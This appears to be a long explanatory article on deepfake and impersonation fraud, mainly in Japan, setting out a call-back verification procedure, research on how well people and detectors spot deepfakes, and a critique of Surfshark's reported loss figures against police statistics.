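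Criminals carry out much of this fraud without imitating a face or voice. In the Japanese executive scams, an accounting employee gets an email in the company president's name ordering them to set up a chat group for a new project. The employee creates the group and sends back the code for joining it, and the "president" then orders a transfer in the chat. A materials supplier in eastern Japan lost about ¥30 million this way. Police heard of 39 such cases in one month, and the criminals got money in 16 of them, an average of about ¥34 million each, according to Jiji Press' *CEO Fraud Up Sharply in Japan* (2026). The National Police Agency believes the criminals take names and email addresses from company websites. Small and medium-sized firms are the usual victims, because their staff work closely with the boss.

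In June 2026 the Italian prime minister's office reported that people were using fake WhatsApp accounts in the name of Alfredo Mantovano, a senior official there, to ask entrepreneurs for money, according to Secolo d'Italia's *La denuncia di Palazzo Chigi* (2026) ("The complaint from Palazzo Chigi").

Fake police officers do not have to resemble a particular person either. Their scams cost victims in Japan ¥50.79 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tobila Systems. In the company's survey, 93% of the people called had already heard of the scam, yet 37.5% believed the caller for at least part of the call. If the face in the Osaka recording was artificial, AI would mainly have hidden the caller's identity and saved the gang from having to find someone who looked like a police officer.

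AI makes the biggest difference when the victim knows the person being impersonated. Molesini might have doubted a stranger who claimed to be Nastasi, but he recognized the voice. In a 2024 Hong Kong case described by Il Post, an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. A video meeting with a deepfake of the company's finance chief convinced him, and the company lost $25 million. Asking to see or hear the person was a reasonable way to expose an impostor before deepfakes, but criminals can now fake the voice or video and offer it themselves.

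Banks and large companies can lose more than individuals whatever the method, so the size of these losses does not measure the effect of AI. A cloned voice alone does not ensure success. The Rubio messages targeted foreign ministers and failed, and an American official called them "not very sophisticated". But the software is cheaper than a silicone mask, and a gang can use it to imitate one person after another. A gang that already has a script, a false secretary and a bank account can add Koizumi's face with little extra work. It still has no way to deal with a target who, like Armani's staff, asks for the request in writing.

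## Deciding whether a call from an official is real

The most reliable way to tell whether such a call is genuine is a call-back check, which means ending the call and contacting the supposed caller through a number or address found independently. The quality of the fake makes no difference to the result, because the recipient stops relying on the caller's face and voice. The FBI recommended the same check in its December 2025 alert about impersonated officials, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. The full procedure has six steps:

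1. Disclose nothing and pay nothing.
2. End the call.
3. Find the office's contact details without the caller's help.
4. Call the office and ask about the call.
5. Talk to a second person before doing what the caller asked.
6. Keep the evidence.

### What each step protects against, and how it can fail

Paying nothing and disclosing nothing limits the damage even if every later step goes wrong. People should withhold small details too, because a date of birth or a colleague's name can make the next call more convincing. They should also never share one-time login codes without verifying the request, according to ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns*, a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team. Someone who has already paid or given out a code should call the bank or secure the account before trying to find out who called.

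Hanging up ends the pressure and stops a fake secretary from bringing in a minister, a general or a lawyer to back him up. Many people would find it rude to hang up on a minister, but saying "I'll call the ministry back" is polite enough, and a genuine secretary has no reason to object. The step fails if the recipient accepts a transfer to "the ministry" instead of hanging up, or resumes the conversation when the callers ring back.

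The contact details are easy to get wrong. If the number comes from the caller, or from a website the caller recommended, the call-back reaches the criminals, who will confirm the caller's story. A web search can also lead to criminals, because they imitate official websites, including that of the Japanese prime minister's office. The FBI has warned of scammers who pose as staff of its complaint center and set up imitation websites. Asking a chatbot is also risky, since the security company Trend Micro found cases in which answers from ChatGPT and Gemini led people to scam sites, according to TECH+'s *ChatGPTやGeminiの回答から詐欺サイトへ、「AIを信じすぎる」リスクに注意* (2026) ("From ChatGPT and Gemini answers to scam sites").

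Koizumi's name has also appeared in imitation web addresses. Mimura (2026), in *中国関連脅威アクター「TA419」、日米のシンクタンク・大学などを狙う認証情報フィッシング* ("China-linked threat actor 'TA419' phishes for logins at Japanese and US think tanks and universities"), reported the security company Proofpoint's findings on a group that used such addresses to steal login details from targets that included defense companies. There is no known connection with the WeChat calls, but a link in an email from "Koizumi's office" is not a safe source of contact details for a call-back.

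The best contact details are ones the recipient had before the call, for instance on a contract, an old letter or a business card. Otherwise, the recipient can use those on the ministry's own website. Japanese ministries use web addresses ending in "go.jp", which only government bodies can register. In a real ministry address, "go.jp" comes immediately before the first single slash, but a criminal can put the same letters earlier in a longer address.

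Calling back on the ministry's real number defeats a forged caller ID, because the call goes to the ministry. The recipient should ask whether anyone there called at that time about that subject. Confirming that a secretary of that name works there is not enough, since a criminal can use a real secretary's name.

A call-back can fail when criminals have taken over a real account. Their messages may appear below years of genuine conversation, and any reply through that account goes to them. Gov1 reported in May 2025 that criminals could use one official's compromised account to reach others. Ordinary accounts are also at risk. In November 2026 the company behind LINE warned of pages advertising a "new LINE VOOM" to collect phone numbers and passwords, according to Keitai Watch's *LINE、サービス終了済の「LINE VOOM」を装う偽ページに注意喚起* (2026) ("LINE warns of fake pages posing as the discontinued LINE VOOM").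 The company had closed the real feature on 30 September. The call-back should therefore use a different channel from the original contact, such as an ordinary telephone call after a message in an app. Anyone who has installed software at the caller's request should also use a different phone, because Android malware in South Korea has intercepted calls that victims made to their banks and connected them to the criminals.

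The check can also fail to confirm a genuine call, because the office may be closed or the person who answers may not know about it. An unconfirmed request is not necessarily fake, but the recipient should wait for confirmation before acting on it.

Talking to a second person ends the isolation that these frauds depend on. That person doesn't need to know about deepfakes, because someone who was not on the call is more likely to ask why a ministry wants money sent to a private account. The recipient has to choose the person, since the callers may supply an accomplice, like the fake lawyer in the Fideuram case. The bank's finance director in that case was acting on its president's request, which shows why a subordinate is a poor choice.

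Keeping evidence helps a bank trace a payment and may help the police connect cases, though it does little to protect the recipient during the call. Useful items are the account name and ID, phone numbers, times, messages, payment details and any recording. People often block the account and delete the chat out of anger or embarrassment, so they should take screenshots first. Staying on the line to collect more evidence is a bad idea because it gives the callers more time to persuade the recipient.

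### Looking and listening for faults

The FBI's December alert also advised people to look for distorted hands, irregular faces, inaccurate shadows, lag and unnatural movements. An obvious fault is a good reason to hang up, though a poor connection can cause lag and a distorted face in a genuine call. Seeing no faults is much weaker evidence that a call is real, because people miss many fakes.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) measured how well people detect deepfakes in amateur footage. Volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers made deepfakes of the recordings with five face-swapping models. A hundred other people each watched 60 videos from a pool of 1,000, half of which were fake, and rated how likely each one was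 to be fake. They were right 78.4% of the time. Another hundred people, who watched better-quality videos from YouTube, were right 74.3% of the time. The typical mistake was to take a fake video for a real one.

Pooling the ratings made them much more accurate. Each video was rated by about six people on average, and their combined judgment was right 92.8% of the time for the home videos and 89.0% for the YouTube videos. This gives some support for asking a second person, although one extra opinion helps less than five. The participants also judged separately, whereas a friend usually hears the recipient's opinion first.

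People can't easily tell when they are likely to misjudge a video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but reported almost the same confidence in their judgments of each.

Someone who hears a politician's voice mostly wants to know whether it is the right person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested this with the voices of 100 public figures in the United States, playing pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asking whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners said yes 69% of the time when both recordings were genuine but came from different occasions, and 59% of the time when the second was an AI clone of the first speaker. When the second was a genuine recording of somebody else of the same sex and a similar age and background, they said yes only 26% of the time. The clones were noticeably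 imperfect, but listeners also often failed to recognize the real voices, so they accepted clones only ten percentage points less often than genuine recordings of the same person.

In most trials the listener could not name the first speaker. Japanese voters know Koizumi's voice better than that, which ought to help them, but people can still miss a clone of a familiar voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognized it as a clone in only 37% of cases.

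Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about whether a voice was real or fake. Each judgment was about a single English clip that was equally likely to be either. Players accepted 29% of the fakes as real and rejected 36% of the genuine clips. They accepted 39% of the fakes made with commercial voice services, which criminals can subscribe to. Players of a similar game in 2021 rejected only 27% of genuine clips and did about equally well on fakes. People seem to have become more suspicious of voices in general without getting better at spotting fakes. Unlike someone answering a telephone call, the players could replay a clip as often as they liked, and they learned the right answer after each one.

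Listening for hesitation doesn't help much either. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on recordings of scam scripts, and they were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They relied heavily on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices. The experiment was very small and used generic voices, so the exact percentage means little, but it shows how a plausible clue can mislead.

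### Asking the caller to do something difficult

A recipient can try to make deepfake software fail by asking the caller to turn sideways or put a hand in front of their face. Any unpredictable request will expose a prepared clip unless the fake aide has an excuse ready. Whether a request exposes a live deepfake depends on the software and the request.

Researchers have worked on such challenge-and-response tests for several years. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed requiring a suspicious caller to do something random, such as knocking three times while giving their name, and having software check the response. *PITCH* (2024) tested 20 tasks against cloned voices, including whistling and speaking while clapping, and found ten useful.

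Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested newer live face swaps. Six volunteers recorded 108 webcam sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36, and a program replaced their face with another person's in real time in the other 72. In each session, they held still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions, usually six. Each action required them to turn their head, change expression, cover part of the face or combine two of these. Software looked for signs of manipulation and checked that they finished each action in time. It let through two of the 72 fakes (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

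To see how much the actions contributed, the researchers compared the detector's scores for fake and genuine sessions. Given one of each, the detector would rate the fake as more suspicious 88% of the time while the person held still and 99% across the actions.

However, covering part of the face lowered the figure from 91% to 84% against one of the two programs, FaceFusion. FaceFusion was running with an option that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, which may explain the drop, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the option off. Turning the head worked somewhat better than holding still against both programs, though with only six volunteers the difference could be chance.

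This makes the common advice to have a caller wave a hand in front of their face less reliable. FaceFusion was using the face-swap model InSwapper-128. According to *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), the same model underlies Haotian AI, a real-time package marketed for deepfake fraud. At least some criminals therefore have access to the kind of face swap that coped well with a hand.

The fakes also took longer to complete an action, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Software can measure this, but a person on a video call can hardly judge a difference of less than a second or tell it apart from network delay.

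The low error rate for fakes in this experiment applies to software that received a high-definition webcam picture directly. A person watching a compressed picture on a phone would probably miss more fakes. A refusal also proves little, because a real minister may well refuse to cover his nose for a stranger, and a fake aide can refuse on his behalf.

A question that only the real person can answer is a better test, because improvements in deepfake software do not help an impostor answer it. In 2024 an executive at Ferrari stopped an impostor by asking about a book that the real person had recommended, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. A code word agreed in advance works the same way, but neither method helps someone who has never met Koizumi.

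### Detection software

Detection software does very well in some tests and very badly in others. Müller and Choong ran a detector on the same clips their listeners heard, and it was right 94.5% of the time. Postiglione and colleagues tested 95 detectors, which averaged 61.0% on the YouTube videos and 53.7% on the home videos, where guessing would score 50%.

The main reason is probably the training material, since a detector does best on fakes and recordings that resemble the examples it learned from. Müller and Choong caution that voice detectors perform poorly on systems they weren't trained on, and their own detector dropped to about 84% on one family of newer speech models. The video detectors were trained on standard research collections, not shaky phone footage. They mostly labeled real videos as fake, which is the opposite of the mistake people made.

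Combining human judgment with detection software helped only with the better footage. When Postiglione and colleagues added the detectors' ratings to the pooled human ratings, accuracy on the YouTube videos rose from 89.0% to 94.1%. Accuracy stayed at about 92% on the home videos, which are more like a video call from somebody's phone.

Automatic warnings about suspicious calls are becoming more common in Japan. Google introduced them there for Android users in June 2026, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Detection and Fraudulent Activity Prevention in Japan and the US*. The entry does not mention calls inside apps such as WeChat. A warning is worth heeding even from a mediocre detector, because the person only has to call back, but the lack of a warning is not a reason to pay.

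### A worked example

The usefulness of any check depends partly on what share of the calls are genuine. Suppose 10,000 people each receive a video call from someone who claims to be a minister, and 1 in 100 of these calls is genuine, giving 100 genuine calls and 9,900 fakes. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, as are the rates for the viewer and the call-back check below.

A viewer who judges by appearance accepts 60% of the genuine calls and 40% of the fakes, or 60 genuine calls and 3,960 fakes. Only 1.5% of these 4,020 calls are genuine. The viewer has some ability to tell real calls from fake ones, but the fakes far outnumber the genuine calls.

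A call-back check confirms 99 of the genuine calls (99%) and about 10 of the fakes (0.1%), so about 91% of confirmed calls are genuine. Two more rows in the table use error rates from the experiments.

| Check | Genuine calls accepted, of 100 | Fakes accepted, of 9,900 | Accepted calls that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's impression, invented rates | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |
| Listeners' rates from Müller and Choong | 64 | 2,851 | 2.2% |
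| Challenge system's rates from Firc and colleagues | 89 | 275 | 24% |
| Call-back check, invented rates | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The calculation is simpler with odds. Before any check, the odds that a call is genuine are 1 to 99. The viewer accepts genuine calls 1.5 times as often as fakes (60% divided by 40%), so if a call looks real, the odds rise to 1.5 to 99. The call-back confirms genuine calls 990 times as often as fakes (99% divided by 0.1%), so a successful call-back alone raises the original odds to 990 to 99, or 10 to 1.

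How much a confirmation by call-back proves depends heavily on how rarely fake calls are confirmed. If 1% of fake calls were confirmed instead of 0.1%, a confirmed call would be genuine only half the time. If the recipient used a number supplied by the caller, practically every fake would be confirmed, and a confirmation would leave the chance that the call was genuine at 1 in 100. Finding the number independently therefore matters more than anything the recipient might notice about the caller's face.

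Even at 91%, roughly one in eleven confirmed calls is fake, which is too many for a large payment. Involving a second person or getting the request in writing can reduce that risk further.

### A WeChat call from "Koizumi's secretary"

Suppose a woman in Tokyo gets a WeChat call from a man who says he is Koizumi's secretary and that the minister wants to speak with her. Koizumi then appears on screen, greets her by name and asks her to help his secretary with an urgent matter.

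She should not agree to any request, whether for money, a document or an introduction to a friend. Asking which office the secretary works for would be useful, because a minister who also sits in parliament has staff at the ministry, in parliament and in his constituency. Then she says she will call back and hangs up. If the secretary offers a direct number to save her time, she can write it down as evidence but should not call it.

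She finds the Ministry of Defense's switchboard number on its website and calls from her ordinary telephone line. She should ask specifically whether anyone from the minister's office contacted her on WeChat at three o'clock, and about what. If the ministry knows nothing and the man claimed to work for Koizumi's parliamentary office, she should call that office too, again using a number she finds herself. If it is evening, she waits until morning. Asking the secretary for proof on WeChat would only give him a chance to send a photograph of an identity card.

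If she is Chinese, like many WeChat users in Japan, she may find it hard to call the ministry's switchboard and ask questions in Japanese. A friend or colleague who speaks the language well can make the call and also serve as the second person. She should save the WeChat ID and the messages before blocking the account, and give them to the police.

Koizumi does make video calls, but that doesn't show that a particular call from him is real. On 10 December 2025 he spoke by video with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, for about 15 minutes, according to Ministry of Defense Japan's *Video Telconference between Defense Minister Koizumi and NATO Secretary General Rutte* (2025). The ministry announced that call publicly. It would hardly announce a private call to a citizen, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether such a call is real. A criminal could also mention the Rutte call to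 sound well informed.

### When officials really do use private apps

One objection is that senior officials sometimes use private messaging apps, so a recipient who distrusts every such contact will offend real officials. In March 2025 the American national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which senior officials, including Hegseth and Rubio, were discussing airstrikes in Yemen. A few months later, a foreign minister who received a Signal message from someone claiming to be Rubio could not have dismissed it just because it came through Signal.

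The objection is right about the app, and the procedure does not treat a private app as proof of fraud. The FBI only tells people not to assume that a message from a senior official is authentic, not to assume that it is fake. For people who often hear from officials, far more than 1 in 100 calls may also be genuine. If half were, a call that looked real to the viewer in the example would be genuine 60% of the time, and one confirmed by a call-back 99.9% of the time. Going by appearance would still mean accepting two fakes for every three genuine calls.

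The objection is harder to answer when an official uses a private app to keep a call secret from the office, because switchboard staff will then deny a genuine call. Suppose call-backs in the original example confirmed only half of the genuine calls instead of 99%. A confirmed call would still be genuine about 83% of the time, but 50 of the 100 real officials would fail the check.

Turning away a real official usually wastes some time and causes a little embarrassment, and the official can try again through the office or send a letter. Money sent to criminals may never be recovered. If a delay would do serious harm, the official is better able to solve the problem than the recipient, for example by telling one person at the ministry to expect the call-back.

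## Checking Surfshark's loss figures

The January study behind Surfshark's warning put losses to deepfake fraud at $128 million for 2020 to 2023, $360 million for 2024 and $1.1 billion for 2025. These figures count money reported lost in news articles or police reports, not all money actually lost.

Surfshark has since changed all three figures. Its *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026), published on 10 November, lists $83 million, $335 million and $2.52 billion for the same years, and $972 million for the first three quarters of 2026.

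### How news articles become a total

For the January study, Surfshark combined the AI Incident Database with an incident database from Resemble AI, a company that sells both AI voice generation and deepfake detection. It kept entries that had news coverage and involved someone producing fake video, images or audio. Among the fraud cases, it looked for articles that clearly stated a loss, sorted those cases into 14 types and added up the losses. It also noted whether each fraud began on social media, and on which platform.

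Such a total leaves out victims who tell nobody and those who tell the police but never appear in the news. Many cases that do reach the news add nothing to the total because the article doesn't mention a sum. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) lists 289 incidents of consumer fraud for 2025, 83% of them with no reported damage, and 41 of corporate fraud, 71% of them with none. All the money in the report's fraud total therefore comes from about 60 incidents. Across the whole database, which also covers sexual and political fakes, 81% of incidents have only one news outlet as their source.

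For its platform figures, Surfshark also assumed that when an article named several platforms, each accounted for an equal share of the loss. If victims lost $300 million to a scheme that ran on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram, Surfshark attributed $100 million to each, even if nearly all the victims had come from Facebook.

Surfshark's data ended in September 2025, so its $1.1 billion total for 2025 appears to cover only nine months. Surfshark gives the end date in its note on methods but labels the total as the 2025 figure and compares it with all of 2024.

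### The November revision

The January and November studies are part of a series. Surfshark has published a new total every few months since mid-2025, and other outlets have reported most of these totals.

| Version | Up to 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $128 million | $359 million | $410 million (first half) | $897 million |
| Autumn 2025 | About $130 million | Nearly $400 million | About $1 billion (part of the year) | Over $1.5 billion |
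| January 2026 | $128 million | $360 million | $1.1 billion (to September) | About $1.6 billion |
| Spring 2026 | | | $1.65 billion | $2.19 billion |
| Mid-2026 | | | | At least $3.7 billion |
| November 2026 | $83 million | $335 million | $2.52 billion (full year) | $3.91 billion |

The mid-2025 row comes from Surfshark's *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million*, the autumn row from IT-Online, and the spring row from KnowBe4's *Deepfake Fraud Causes Billions in Losses* (2026). IT-Online also reported the mid-2026 total.

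Losses tripled from 2024 to 2025 in Surfshark's January figures but rose 7.5-fold in its November figures. Most of the difference comes from the fourth quarter of 2025, which the January figures left out. Surfshark now puts losses in that quarter at $1.26 billion, nearly 90% of the amount added to its 2025 total. Its figure for January to September rose by only about $150 million, to about $1.26 billion.

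The same subtraction works for 2024. Surfshark puts losses at $1.44 billion for the twelve months to September 2025, so losses must have been about $180 million in the last quarter of 2024 and about $155 million in the nine months before it. On these figures, losses in the first nine months of 2025 were about eight times those in the same months of 2024. The January study compared nine months of 2025 with all twelve months of 2024, which made the growth look smaller than it was in Surfshark's own data.

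Whether losses rose or fell in 2026 depends on the months one compares. Losses in the first three quarters were $972 million, about 23% less than the $1.26 billion in the same months of 2025. Surfshark emphasizes that losses over the twelve months to September 2026 rose 55%, from $1.44 billion to $2.24 billion. Both calculations are correct. The twelve-month period includes the record fourth quarter of 2025, when losses were about $1.08 billion higher than a year earlier, and this outweighs a fall of about $290 million in the other nine months. Surfshark mentions that the fourth quarter drove much of the rise, but it doesn't mention the fall.

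Since that quarter, losses have fallen to $452 million, $315 million and then $206 million. Some of the decline may disappear later. Large frauds often become public only after an arrest or a trial, so the figures for the most recent quarters are probably the least complete. The number of incidents rose by 24% over the same nine months, from 651 to 809, although growth slowed from 47% in the first quarter to 3% in the third.

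Surfshark also added the OECD's monitor as a source for its November study. Some of the monitor's summaries are unreliable, including the one of the Koizumi calls. Adding sources greatly changes the number of incidents. In mid-2025 Surfshark counted 150 incidents for all of 2024 and 580 for the first half of 2025, almost four times as many. It now counts 399 for 2024 and 970 for 2025, or 2.4 times as many. The 580 and the 399 are not directly comparable because they come from different collections.

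Surfshark's incident count for 2024 more than doubled, but its loss figure for that year fell from $360 million to $335 million, so the company must have removed some losses, reduced them or moved them to another year. The total for 2020 to 2023 fell by about a third.

Surfshark's loss figures could have been badly inflated if it had copied from the OECD monitor without checking. OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) treats an article of general fraud statistics as one incident, with $893 million in American losses and £1.28 billion in British fraud. Another entry (OECD, 2025) lists a newspaper guide to scammers' tactics as an incident. Surfshark evidently did not copy the sums in the first entry, because its totals for all years are lower, at $705 million for the United States and $177 million for the United Kingdom.

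### The Malaysian half-billion

With so few incidents supplying the money, one bad entry can distort the whole series. The January figure very probably contains one from Malaysia.

In 2025 Michael Chong, who runs the complaints department of the Malaysian Chinese Association, a political party, held a press conference about deepfake videos advertising fake investments. According to New Straits Times' *AI deepfakes of PM, tycoons used in scams* (2025), Chong said that "these scams" had cost RM2.11 billion across 13,956 cases in the previous year, and that the videos were spreading through Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The AI Incident Database, one of Surfshark's two sources, includes the article.

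At the mid-2025 exchange rate of about 4.2 ringgit to the dollar, RM2.11 billion was roughly $500 million. A third of that is $167 million, the loss Surfshark assigned to Telegram in January. Malaysia's total in the spring version also fits. Digital Journal's *The global reach of deepfakes revealed* reported it as $502 million, with 99.7% coming from investment schemes. The two matches seem unlikely to be a coincidence, but only Surfshark's underlying data can confirm the connection. Surfshark links to its research material from both studies, and a single Malaysian entry of about $500 million would be enough to confirm it.

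If the link is right, Surfshark counted money that Malaysians lost in 2024 as a loss in 2025, and most of it probably had nothing to do with deepfakes. The Star's *Ex-rep turns the tables on deepfake scam ring* (2025) reports the same press conference differently. In its account, Chong cites police statistics on 13,956 "scam cases", with 85% of the victims lured through social media, and does not attribute the whole sum to deepfakes. Even in the New Straits Times version, he said the videos had become rampant over the previous four or five months, too recently to explain a whole year of losses in 2024.

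Malaysian police investigated 454 fraud cases involving deepfake technology in 2024, with losses of RM2.72 million, according to Malay Mail (2025). Chong's sum is nearly 800 times as large. The police figure is too low to be the true total, though. OECD's *Deepfake Scams Lead to Significant Financial Losses in Malaysia* (2024) gives the same RM2.72 million in an entry from August 2024, so the police count may have stopped well before December. The count also seems to consist mainly of phone calls using cloned voices, and may leave out victims of fake video advertisements. The real loss to deepfakes in Malaysia was probably somewhere between the two sums.

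RM2.11 billion is doubtful even as a total for all scams. Securities Commission Malaysia's *Keynote Speech on The Evolving Scam Landscape* (2025) cites police figures of RM1.6 billion for 2024, in more than 35,000 cases. The Sun Daily's *Malaysians lose RM1.47 billion to investment scams in 2025* (2026) reports that police put 2025 losses to investment scams of every kind at RM1.47 billion.

The entry would also explain a jump in Surfshark's figures. In mid-2025, its total for all celebrity investment fraud since 2019 was $401 million, so it cannot have included the Malaysian sum. By the autumn, the figure for 2025 had risen from $410 million to about $1 billion. The Malaysian sum, which came from one politician's remark, could account for most of that increase and almost half of the $1.1 billion that Surfshark later quoted to Japanese voters.

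### A European network and an Indonesian estimate

The record figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 may depend just as much on one case. The largest consumer fraud in Resemble AI's database for 2025 is listed at $700 million, more than half of all the consumer losses there. It may well be a network selling fake cryptocurrency investments that European police broke up in October and November. The network had processed more than €700 million, according to Riehle's *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled* (2026). Eurojust's *Decisive actions against cryptocurrency scammers earning over EUR 600 million* (2025), apparently about the same network, puts the victims' losses at over €600 million, then a little under $700 million.

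Surfshark's country figures suggest that it added this case, or a similar one, after the spring. When a fraud affects several countries, the company divides the loss equally among them. In the spring version, three European countries were in the worldwide top ten, and the third of them, Spain, had losses of $56 million. By November, 14 European countries had losses of more than $50 million each. Many separate frauds could have produced that pattern, but a few very large losses split equally would produce it more easily.

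Victims lost a great deal of money to this network, but it is less clear how much of it they lost because of deepfakes. Riehle mentions companies whose social media campaigns used impersonation and deepfake content. *International Takedown of Cryptocurrency Fraud Network Laundering over EUR 700 Million*, in Albanian Daily News, describes false advertisements of this general kind as "often using deepfake videos". Some victims will have seen a deepfake and others an ordinary photograph with an invented quotation, and call center staff did much of the persuading afterward. The network had presumably been taking money for a long time before the raids, so if Surfshark dated the loss by the news, the peak in late 2025 shows when the police acted rather than when people paid.

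Surfshark's loss figure for Indonesia includes money that may never have been lost. The security company Group-IB studied fraudsters who used deepfake images to get past lenders' identity checks, and estimated "potential losses" in the country at $138.5 million. Surfshark's mid-2025 study also calls these losses "potential" but includes them in its total, despite its stated rule of using only losses clearly reported in an article. The estimate accounts for nearly all of the $139 million in the study's biometric fraud category. Indonesia's total has since risen from $139 million in the spring to $615 million in November, the second highest in the world. Because the increase of $476 million took only months, it probably includes at least one more very large entry.

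The following table shows how much Surfshark's loss figures depend on the two largest doubtful cases. It assumes that the November figures still include $500 million for Malaysia in the first nine months of 2025 and $700 million for the European network in the fourth quarter. It removes both amounts entirely, which overcorrects because some of those victims did fall for deepfakes.

| Comparison | As published | Without the Malaysian sum | Without either sum |
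|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in 2025 | $2.52 billion | $2.02 billion | $1.32 billion |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 7.5 times | 6.0 times | 3.9 times |
| January to September 2026 compared with the same months of 2025 | 23% lower | 28% higher | 28% higher |
| Twelve months to September 2026 compared with the twelve months before | 55% higher | 138% higher | 64% higher |

The growth from 2024 to 2025 is still large in every column, but the apparent 23% fall in 2026 becomes an increase without the Malaysian sum. That entry is probably wrong, so the fall is poor evidence that deepfake fraud is receding.

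### What people lost the money to

In the January study, investment fraud that used fakes of famous people caused 80% of the 2025 losses, or $886 million. The Malaysian sum would make up more than half of that. In the November study, which covers all years since 2020, investment scams account for 45% of losses ($1.75 billion) and 33% of fraud cases (254 of 768). Finance and banking fraud follows with $1.14 billion, then corporate fraud with $545 million, fake product endorsements with $277 million and romance scams with $179 million.

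Investment fraud has the most cases however the large entries are treated, but its lead in money lost depends on the Malaysian and European sums. Without them, its total would drop to about $550 million, level with corporate fraud and far behind banking fraud.

The November study also sorts the cases by how the criminals first reached the victim.

| First contact | Fraud cases | Share of cases | Losses | Share of losses |
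|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 438 | 57% | $2.16 billion | 55% |
| Phone calls | 93 | 12% | $181 million | 5% |
| Websites | 65 | 8% | $765 million | 20% |
| Messaging apps | 46 | 6% | $84 million | 2% |
| Video calls | 25 | 3% | $363 million | 9% |
| Deceiving an identity check | 25 | 3% | $276 million | 7% |

Video call scams were rare, with only 25 cases, but losses averaged $14.5 million per case, against about $1.9 million for phone calls, mainly because criminals used video calls on companies in live meetings and on victims of romance scams. The averages include cases without a stated loss, and with so few video cases, a few large losses determine the average. Surfshark's category covers both live and prerecorded video, so the figure doesn't measure live deepfakes alone.

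Surfshark's breakdown of losses by channel has changed considerably. In mid-2026, IT-Online reported losses of $62 million through "video platforms", out of a total of at least $3.7 billion. By November the total had risen by about $200 million, but the figure for video calls had risen by $301 million. New cases alone can't explain a larger rise in one category than in the total unless Surfshark removed other cases, so it probably moved some existing cases into the category. The mid-2026 breakdown also included $911 million under "impersonation fraud", a category that no longer appears.

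Surfshark's figure for messaging apps, by contrast, fell. In January, it attributed $366 million in losses to WhatsApp and Telegram together for 2025 alone, but it now attributes only $84 million to all messaging apps for the whole period. Surfshark used to divide a loss among the platforms named and now assigns each case to one main channel, so the drop reflects a reclassification of the same frauds rather than a change in criminals' habits.

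The losses in a category can also shrink sharply. In the spring, Surfshark called the impersonation of family members a particularly concerning trend in the United States, with $124 million in losses, as quoted by KnowBe4. In November, Surfshark included family impersonation in a group of miscellaneous frauds with combined losses of $14.6 million. The total for the United States barely changed, from $712 million to $705 million, so Surfshark may have moved those losses to another category, or dropped them and added others of similar size.

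Calls from fake officials belong in that miscellaneous group, which covers impersonation of government agencies, sexual blackmail and fake photographs of lost pets. It has 185 cases but less than 1% of the losses. In the mid-2025 study, the Crosetto fraud was an example in a similar group of four categories, which accounted for $2.5 million of the $897 million lost. The Koizumi calls would add one case but would not change the loss total, since no loss was reported. They could count as messaging, because the fake secretary first made contact on WeChat, or as video, because the fake minister appeared on screen.

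Almost all of the billions in losses that Surfshark reports therefore come from other kinds of fraud. A Japanese reader would be mistaken to link the $1.1 billion to calls from a fake minister.

### The Japanese police figures

Japan has much better statistics on fraud in general. Victims there lost ¥324.11 billion in 2025, 62.8% more than in 2024, according to preliminary figures that the National Police Agency released on 12 February 2026. BrokersView's *Japan’s 2025 Fraud Crisis Exposes Risks of Social Media Hype* (2026) gives the breakdown:

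- ¥141.42 billion in 27,758 cases of "special fraud", in which criminals pose as relatives, officials or police. Fake police officers took about 70% of this money.
- ¥127.47 billion in 9,538 cases of social media investment fraud, the police category for investment scams that begin on social media, often with a false celebrity endorsement.
- ¥55.22 billion in 5,604 cases of romance fraud.

BrokersView is a trade site and not the police, but its numbers are consistent. The three parts add up to the total. Its growth rates imply 2024 losses of about ¥87.1 billion for investment fraud and ¥40.1 billion for romance fraud. Together these make ¥127.2 billion, the same sum The Japan Times reported from the police agency's annual white paper. This 2024 total for both kinds of fraud is easy to confuse with the ¥127.47 billion lost to investment fraud alone in 2025.

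Losses from fake police fraud are still growing. Victims lost ¥38.93 billion in the first half of 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Tobila Systems puts losses for the first half of 2026 at ¥50.79 billion, 30% more.

The police revise their figures too, but by much less. In January, Toyama Prefectural Police (2026), in *特殊詐欺及びＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺の現状* ("The current state of special fraud and social media investment and romance fraud"), put the prefecture's losses for 2025 at ¥1,659.0 million. The final figure, in May, was ¥1,677.0 million, about 1% higher, with one case fewer. Toyama is a single small prefecture, but the difference from Surfshark makes sense. By early January the police have nearly all the reports they will count for the year, whereas a database of news articles keeps growing as people add sources or find older stories.

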